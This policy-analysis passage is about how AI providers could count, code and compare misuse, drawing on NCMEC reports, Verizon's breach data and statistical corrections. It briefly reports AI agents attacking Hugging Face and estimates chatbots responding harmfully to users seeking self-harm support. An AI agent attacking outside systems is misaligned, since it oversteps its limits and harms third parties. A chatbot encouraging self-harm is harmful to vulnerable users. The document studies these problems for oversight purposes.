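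The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues for keeping this kind of exchange separate from official reporting. It defines information sharing as a continuous, mutual exchange that depends on trust, and incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set threshold. If companies had to officially report whatever they told each other, they would tell each other less. The Forum also warns that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently, and that broad ones bury serious cases under trivial ones. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing.

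The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion, since they would have to do the reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, instead recommends making it mandatory to report near misses. It notes that California officials didn't consider the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face reportable under the state's law, although the attack revealed important safety failures.

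Requiring AI providers to report every scam request their models refuse would produce millions of routine filings, like those in the EU's moderation database. But providers should report a blocked attempt at mass poisoning to a regulator. The scheme could set a severity threshold for individual reports and have providers report other refusals only as totals.

AI providers could use the same misuse codes in private exchanges and official reports while keeping the two channels separate. Drug companies use MedDRA in clinical trials, in their own safety files and in reports to regulators, though each has different rules about who sees the data. Shared misuse codes would let an analyst compare the private exchanges with the official reports without either channel triggering duties in the other.

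### What could move providers

Legal protection would address the objection that McGregor considers most important. One model is US aviation, where pilots can report safety problems to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, NASA removes the pilots' names, and the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange, but TinyFish has so far found no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose through it.

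Legal protection for incident reports could take evidence away from victims. A law could limit this by protecting only the report, not the facts behind it. A scam victim could then still demand the provider's logs, but couldn't use the coded incident record as an admission. American hospitals have had a similar arrangement since 2005. Analyses prepared for patient-safety organizations are privileged, but medical records are not. Protection alone doesn't make reports complete, though. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents.

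Useful data would give providers a positive reason to take part. Suppose a provider bans 500 scam operators a year and 50 of them also have accounts with a competitor. If the two companies share identifiers for their cases, each can find operators it had missed. The pool should be open only to providers that contribute, because otherwise the easiest strategy would be to read everyone else's cases and submit none. But this benefit comes mainly from shared identifiers. A provider can ban a scammer without caring whether a competitor coded the case as romance or investment fraud, so pooling data would do less to improve the categories.

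Tools could remove some of the obstacles to adopting a shared scheme. Software that suggested codes from an investigator's notes and flagged possible matches in other companies' cases would save staff time and produce standard records as a by-product. CVE spread partly because security teams got its numbers from scanners they were already using. Tools are cheap and nobody is likely to oppose them, but they won't be enough to bring in a company whose lawyers don't want the records to exist.

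*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that developers could also pay a deposit before joining a reporting framework and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. This would discourage developers from joining for the publicity and then filing nothing. But they can avoid the deposit by not joining, so it would do more to keep members active than to recruit them.

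Large customers could also apply pressure, as the US military did with CVE in 2004. A government or a bank could buy AI services only from providers that publish misuse totals in the shared codes. Scanner makers could add CVE numbers at almost no cost, but publishing misuse totals exposes a provider to lawsuits and bad press. Buyers would therefore have to offer contracts large enough to justify the risk. Smaller providers without such customers would be unaffected.

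Only a legal duty would reach providers that don't want to take part. The easiest first step would be to require the shared codes in the incident reports that California and the EU already demand. Those reports are few, so this would add little work but would miss most fraud and sexual imagery. A wider duty to report totals for every type of misuse would need the protections described above and staff at the receiving agency who check the figures and can demand corrections.

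These measures would probably work best if the protection and the tools came first. Providers could then practice on confidential cases, find out which codes cause problems, and fix them before publishing any totals. But they might get used to sharing privately and resist publishing anything, so the agreement to protect their reports should set a date by which they all publish.

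## Comparing misuse across organizations

Suppose two providers publish their fraud totals on the agreed date, in the same codes. Provider A reports 2,700 fraud accounts and provider B reports 480. A reader might conclude that A has the bigger problem, but the totals don't show that, because a published count combines several factors:

published count = exposure × true misuse rate × share detected × share reported × share coded correctly

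Exposure is the amount of use that analysts compare incident counts with, such as the number of active accounts. The table gives invented figures used to calculate the two totals. It leaves out innocent accounts that a provider counts as fraud, which a later formula covers.

| Factor | Provider A | Provider B | What a shared scheme changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 10 million | 2 million | Defines "active", but can't make a provider publish the figure |
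| Accounts running fraud | 10,000 (0.1%) | 6,000 (0.3%) | Nothing |
| Detected | 6,000 (60%) | 1,200 (20%) | Nothing |
| Reported | 3,000 (50%) | 600 (50%) | Defines which cases to report, but a provider can still withhold some |
| Coded as fraud | 2,700 (90%) | 480 (80%) | Reduces errors |

A's total is more than five times B's, although fraud is three times as common on B's service. Better coding would help only a little. If B coded 90% of its cases correctly, as A does, its total would rise to 540. Dividing each total by active accounts would then give 0.027% for both providers, making them look equally safe. This comparison would still be distorted because A detects 60% of its fraud accounts and B detects 20%.

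### A surge that came mostly from one company

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, a hotline that receives reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's published count of reports linked to generative AI, which has several of these problems, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

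Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes about 1.1 million of them to Amazon AI Services, which had found possible abuse material in data for training AI models. According to its own transparency report, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models and filed 1,098,047 reports. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of them and retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. Amazon (2026) gave the same figures in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

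Nearly three-quarters of the reports described a company checking its training data. Almost none of these reports were correct, and none involved misuse of an AI system.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how the public misunderstood a count of AI-related reports. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC's hotline had received 485,000 such reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, and it later said that none of those involved AI-generated material. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the misunderstanding, which lasted half a year, until Bloomberg's reporters asked what the number meant.

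NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, it meant that a file was believed to be AI-generated. Companies also ticked it when they found known abuse images in training data, or when a user typed a request for such images. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the checkbox with more detailed options. NCMEC answered that it was modernizing the form, but that the quality of reports would still depend on what companies chose to enter. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor the digital fingerprints that would identify them.

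A separate facet for what the AI contributed would have distinguished a scan of training data from a user generating images. But companies used the existing checkbox for other things even though it had a definition, much as X applied "synthetic media" to nearly everything in the EU's moderation database.

In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) broke down the reports that did not come from Amazon AI Services:

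| What the report involved | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Altering abuse material with AI tools, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | More than 3,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | More than 12,000 |
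| AI's role unclear | More than 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, roughly 70,000 fewer than the 400,000 reports that remain when Amazon's are excluded. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) states that NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports, which would account for the gap. By these figures, at least 185,000 reports describe misuse by users. If all the unclear reports did too, the total would be about 385,000.

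"22 times as many reports as last year" was a poor measure of the growth in misuse, though misuse probably did grow. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that counts images separately, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

NCMEC's figures also show how much a change in reporting can affect a count. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023. Congress required them to report it in 2024, and in 2025 they filed 105,877. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and thinks the new figure is closer to the real extent of trafficking. If California required providers to report fraud, the number of reports would jump similarly, but that wouldn't mean fraud had increased.

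### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Amazon's scanner wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,800 of the items it scanned, if "billions" of items means at least two billion. But real abuse material was so rare that 99.6% of the flagged items were false alarms. Providers face the same problem when they search millions of ordinary accounts for a few scammers.

An analyst can correct for it if she knows two things about the classifier. Sensitivity is the share of real misuse that it flags, and specificity is the share of innocent use that it leaves alone. The observed rate is the share of accounts it flags, rightly or wrongly. Then:

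true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose providers C and D each screen 100,000 accounts, of which 3.5% are running scams.

| | Provider C | Provider D |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Scam accounts flagged, out of 3,500 | 3,150 | 2,450 |
| Innocent accounts flagged, out of 96,500 | 4,825 | 965 |
| Observed rate | About 8.0% | About 3.4% |

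C and D have the same true rate of fraud, though C appears to have more than twice as much. The formula gives (0.07975 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02975 ÷ 0.85 = 3.5% for C, and 0.02415 ÷ 0.69 = 3.5% for D.

D's uncorrected figure is almost right only because its classifier's errors happened to nearly cancel out. The classifier missed 1,050 scam accounts and wrongly flagged 965 innocent ones. If the true rate doubled to 7%, D would observe only about 5.8%.

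When misuse is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If C assumed a specificity of 0.94 instead of 0.95, the formula would give 2.4%, and if it assumed 0.96, 4.6%. At a true rate of 0.1%, an error of that size would shift the estimate by more than the true rate and could make it negative.

It is therefore better for people to review flagged accounts before the provider counts them. If the review removes nearly all the false alarms, the analyst need only divide the number of confirmed cases by the sensitivity. Amazon did this review only after filing its reports, so the hotline's total was very misleading for a long time.

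Measuring sensitivity is harder, because someone has to look for scams among accounts the classifier didn't flag. The figure also goes out of date as scammers learn what gets them banned. A provider that kept using last year's sensitivity would probably underestimate this year's fraud.

### Estimating the operations nobody found

Two providers can compare their lists of misuse incidents to estimate how many incidents both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

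Suppose one provider finds 60 fraud operations and another finds 50, and ten operations appear on both lists. The first provider found ten of the second provider's 50, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all operations, its 60 are a fifth of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300

The providers know of 100 different operations between them (60 + 50 − 10), so by this estimate about 200 went unseen. Because there are only ten matches, chance alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 190 to 570 operations.

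The estimate depends heavily on recognizing matches. If the providers noticed only five of the ten matches, the calculation would give 60 × 50 ÷ 5, or 600 operations, instead of 300. The method therefore requires shared identifiers and matching rules, which a common scheme can supply.

The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an operation on one list is as likely as any other to be on the second. This assumption is doubtful for misuse, for at least three reasons.

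Providers give each other tips, and these tips can make fraud seem less common than it is. Suppose the first provider tells the second about ten operations that the second would otherwise have missed. Each list would then have 60 operations, with 20 in common, and the estimate would fall to 180, though the true number was still 300. Each record should therefore note whether the provider found the case on its own, so that analysts can leave cases found through tips out of the comparison.

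Clumsy operators are also easier for everyone to catch. Suppose 100 of the 300 operations are clumsy and 200 are careful. The first provider finds half the clumsy ones and 5% of the careful ones, for a total of 60. The second finds 40% of the clumsy ones and 5% of the careful ones, for a total of 50. About 20 operations would be on both lists, nearly all of them clumsy. The estimate would then be only about 150, and it would miss the skilled groups that worry investigators most.

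The third problem makes the estimate too high instead of too low. An operator who uses only one company's model can never appear on the other company's list, so the two lists will have few matches. Analysts can't assume that these errors cancel out. A third list would let them check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others. A bank's list would be especially useful, since banks find fraud through payments instead of conversations.

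Public databases are a poor choice for estimating the total number of misuse incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports, so a widely covered story is likely to appear in both. Comparing them might show how many newsworthy incidents each one missed, but not how many incidents never made the news.

### Separating harm from exposure

For self-driving cars, McGregor asks whether the technology is getting safer on a "miles traveled basis". Misuse has no obvious equivalent of a mile. Accounts, conversations, and people who receive scam messages are all possible units, and a misuse rate would measure something different with each.

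Mengesha and colleagues developed a method called SORT that makes analysts choose the unit before they count anything. A question has four parts:

- Subject: who or what is at risk
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period

A rate measures how many risk events happen per period among subjects with a given opportunity. A provider might ask how many of the accounts active on its service ran a romance scam each quarter. A bank might ask how many of its customers who received a romance-scam message paid money each year. The bank's question is closer to the harm, but nobody knows how many customers received a message, whereas the provider knows how many accounts it has.

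The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. Read the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine partial sources, such as surveys and user numbers.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The answer is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates. The problem then falls into one of four groups, depending on the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. It is "escalating" if harm per unit is rising while exposure is steady or rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is not. If exposure is falling, the problem is "receding" if harm per unit is also falling and "concentrating" if it is not. Problems whose trends are too weak or uncertain to judge are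 "unclassifiable".

#### A test on chatbots and self-harm

For their main example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm in conversations where users sought support. This is not misuse, but it is a useful test of the method.

No single source had the answer, so the estimate combined several. The number of US chatbot users was estimated from web traffic and published user figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the estimate applied that share to every chatbot. It also used OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly.

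| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by about two-thirds while the share of conversations that went badly fell by almost half, a result classified as "mitigating". Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the probability of "mitigating" was about 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

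The example shows why a rising count doesn't prove that a technology is becoming more dangerous per use, but its numbers are less reliable. The 0.15% figure is in both the harm and the exposure estimates, so dividing one by the other cancels it out. The estimated fall in harm per use therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, on conversations it chose because they were challenging. If other companies' chatbots didn't improve as quickly, the true fall was smaller.

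Incident databases would have been a far worse source of cases. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in the OECD's incident monitor for 2024 and three for 2025.

#### Why misuse is harder

The method worked less well for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by measuring exposure as a broad population instead of the people criminals had targeted, which they call a weak denominator. If criminals made twice as many fake calls to the same population, measured exposure would not change, and the technology would appear more harmful per person.

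Self-driving car companies have to count their miles, but the number of people scammers contact isn't public, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. Providers could supply some of the missing data because they can see some attempts that never reach a victim, which is another reason to record blocked attempts.

### What 296 deepfake incidents show

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used ideas from disease surveillance to try to learn more from news-based data. Health agencies rarely know the exact number of infections, but they can often tell whether an outbreak is starting, growing or settling at a steady level. The study looked for similar phases in AI incidents.

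It first tested the approach on self-driving cars, because official records were available for comparison. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. If the AI Incident Database were a good guide to the collisions, the series from the two sources would rise and fall together. The correlation was only 0.12, and phases calculated from the two sources agreed hardly more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.06). McGregor, who co-wrote the study, founded the database, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

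For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no official record to compare. They took 296 incidents from the database, covering March 2017 to September 2025, and adjusted the monthly counts in three ways:

1. They estimated how many recent incidents had not yet reached the database.
2. As a stand-in for exposure, they used the number of stars (bookmarks from users) that eight deepfake projects had on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each star lost half its weight after 24 months.
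3. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to allow for changes in public attention.

They treated whatever these adjustments didn't explain as a measure of risk, and used an algorithm to find lasting changes in it. The algorithm found one in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Risk then stayed above its long-term average for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they varied how quickly the weight given to stars declined and changed several statistical settings.

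That makes the result stable, but not necessarily accurate. GitHub stars measure developers' interest in a few free projects, and are weak evidence of how many people use a commercial app to make fake nude images of a classmate. Adjusting for searches may also remove some real misuse, since people search for the word "deepfake" more when deepfakes spread. If the same database tracked car crashes so poorly, there is little reason to assume it tracks deepfakes well.

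Choosing the label also required judgment. The study's full set of rules classified the latest period as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues called it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the risk overall. They argue that experts should make such decisions, using the statistics as one input.

They also compared risk before and after various policies. Risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after later, broader measures such as the EU's AI Act. Their explanation is that a platform can block content at one point, while a law can't reach anonymous users of free software. This is plausible, but many other things changed during those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from those of the policies.

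People want such findings badly enough to overlook the caveats. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar conclusion to a "study".

### How Verizon pools other people's data

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, has spent years combining records from organizations that don't naturally record the same things. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the 19th edition, covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Almost a hundred contributors supplied data, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate computer break-ins.

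Verizon can combine records from different contributors because it puts them all into one vocabulary, VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing). VERIS has four main facets, much like the seven proposed for misuse: who acted, what they did, which asset they affected, and how they affected it. Some contributors record incidents in VERIS themselves, while others send data in their own format for Verizon to convert.

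Software checks each record against VERIS's rules. Verizon generally leaves out incidents with fewer than seven details filled in, except for confirmed breaches and attacks that flood a service with traffic. When it calculates percentages, Verizon drops "unknown" entries but counts "other" entries, because in those cases the contributor knew the answer and VERIS had no term for it.

A misuse scheme could copy most of this. Providers could keep their internal categories, as long as somebody could convert them to the shared ones. Verizon also shows how to report a change in categories. The share of breaches that began with stolen or guessed passwords fell from 22% in the previous edition to 13%, partly because Verizon added "pretexting" to the list of starting points. In pretexting, an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. Verizon calculated that the share would have been 16% without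 the new category, so the addition explains three of the nine percentage points.

VERIS can't turn the contributors' records into a representative sample. The contributors change over time, and for this edition Verizon also collected more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns. The record number of breaches is therefore weak evidence that breaches increased. Verizon doesn't claim that its data represents all breaches, and acknowledges that common types such as ransomware may be overrepresented.

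In an appendix, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns against another mistake. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but this doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack, because the figure covers only organizations that suffered a breach, noticed it, and had it reported. Similarly, if romance scams made up 48% of providers' published cases, it wouldn't follow that they made up 48% of all AI misuse.

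Verizon's data is also anonymous, which probably makes companies more willing to contribute but prevents Verizon from linking a famous breach to its own record of it. Providers that wanted to estimate the number of unseen operations from overlapping lists would need to keep a way to match cases, such as the private comparison of identifiers described earlier.

The 2026 edition includes the kind of comparison that a misuse scheme would make routine. Anthropic supplied data on 793 banned actors, coded in ATT&CK. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods these actors had sought AI help with. In Verizon's own data, 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same as a year earlier. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing succeed more often against organizations. Neither company could have made this comparison alone, but the evidence is indirect because one percentage describes what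 attackers asked an AI for and the other describes successful attacks.

### The smallest table worth publishing

Some providers already publish some of the information needed for a comparison, such as Anthropic's counts of banned accounts and OpenAI's descriptions of disrupted operations. In November 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute found no misuse reports on Meta's AI models and none from xAI.

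An annual table with five rows for each broad type of misuse would be enough to begin with. The table shows these rows for fraud at providers A and B from the start of this section. We assume that both providers now report every confirmed case and code it correctly, and that their lists of operations are the ones with ten matches.

| Fraud, one year | Provider A | Provider B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
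| Active accounts | 10 million | 2 million | 12 million |
| Accounts banned for fraud, after human review | 6,000 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| Operations behind those accounts | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Operations that the other provider also found | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fraud accounts in a random sample of 10,000 that nobody had flagged | 4 | 24 | Not added |

A heading would give the scheme's version, and a note would give the number of cases investigators had left undetermined. Without that number, a provider could lower its total by never deciding the hard cases.

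The last row lets a reader estimate how many fraud accounts each provider missed. Four in a sample of 10,000 suggest about 4,000 among A's 10 million accounts. Adding the 6,000 that A banned gives 10,000, or 0.1%. For B, 24 in 10,000 suggest about 4,800 among its 2 million accounts. Adding the 1,200 that B banned gives 6,000, or 0.3%. The samples are small, so the plausible range is about 0.07% to 0.16% for A and 0.21% to 0.42% for B. Those ranges don't overlap, so the reader could be fairly confident that fraud is more common at B.

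This row also takes the most labor to fill in. At three minutes an account, reviewing each provider's sample would take 500 hours. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, so the provider's own staff should probably do the reading under strict privacy rules, while outsiders check how they drew the sample. An AI model could do the reading more cheaply, but if it resembled the provider's fraud detector, it would miss the same scams. Even careful reviewers will miss some, because a conversation doesn't always reveal the user's intent.

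The table would leave out some misuse. A provider may not see the people who use another company's app built on its model, and nobody counts the users of models that run on private computers. If scammers moved to those models, fraud would appear to fall at every provider.

Providers may well publish the first four rows but leave out the fifth, because it is an estimate of their own failures. Without the fifth row, though, A and B would look equally safe, because each has banned 0.06% of its active accounts for fraud.
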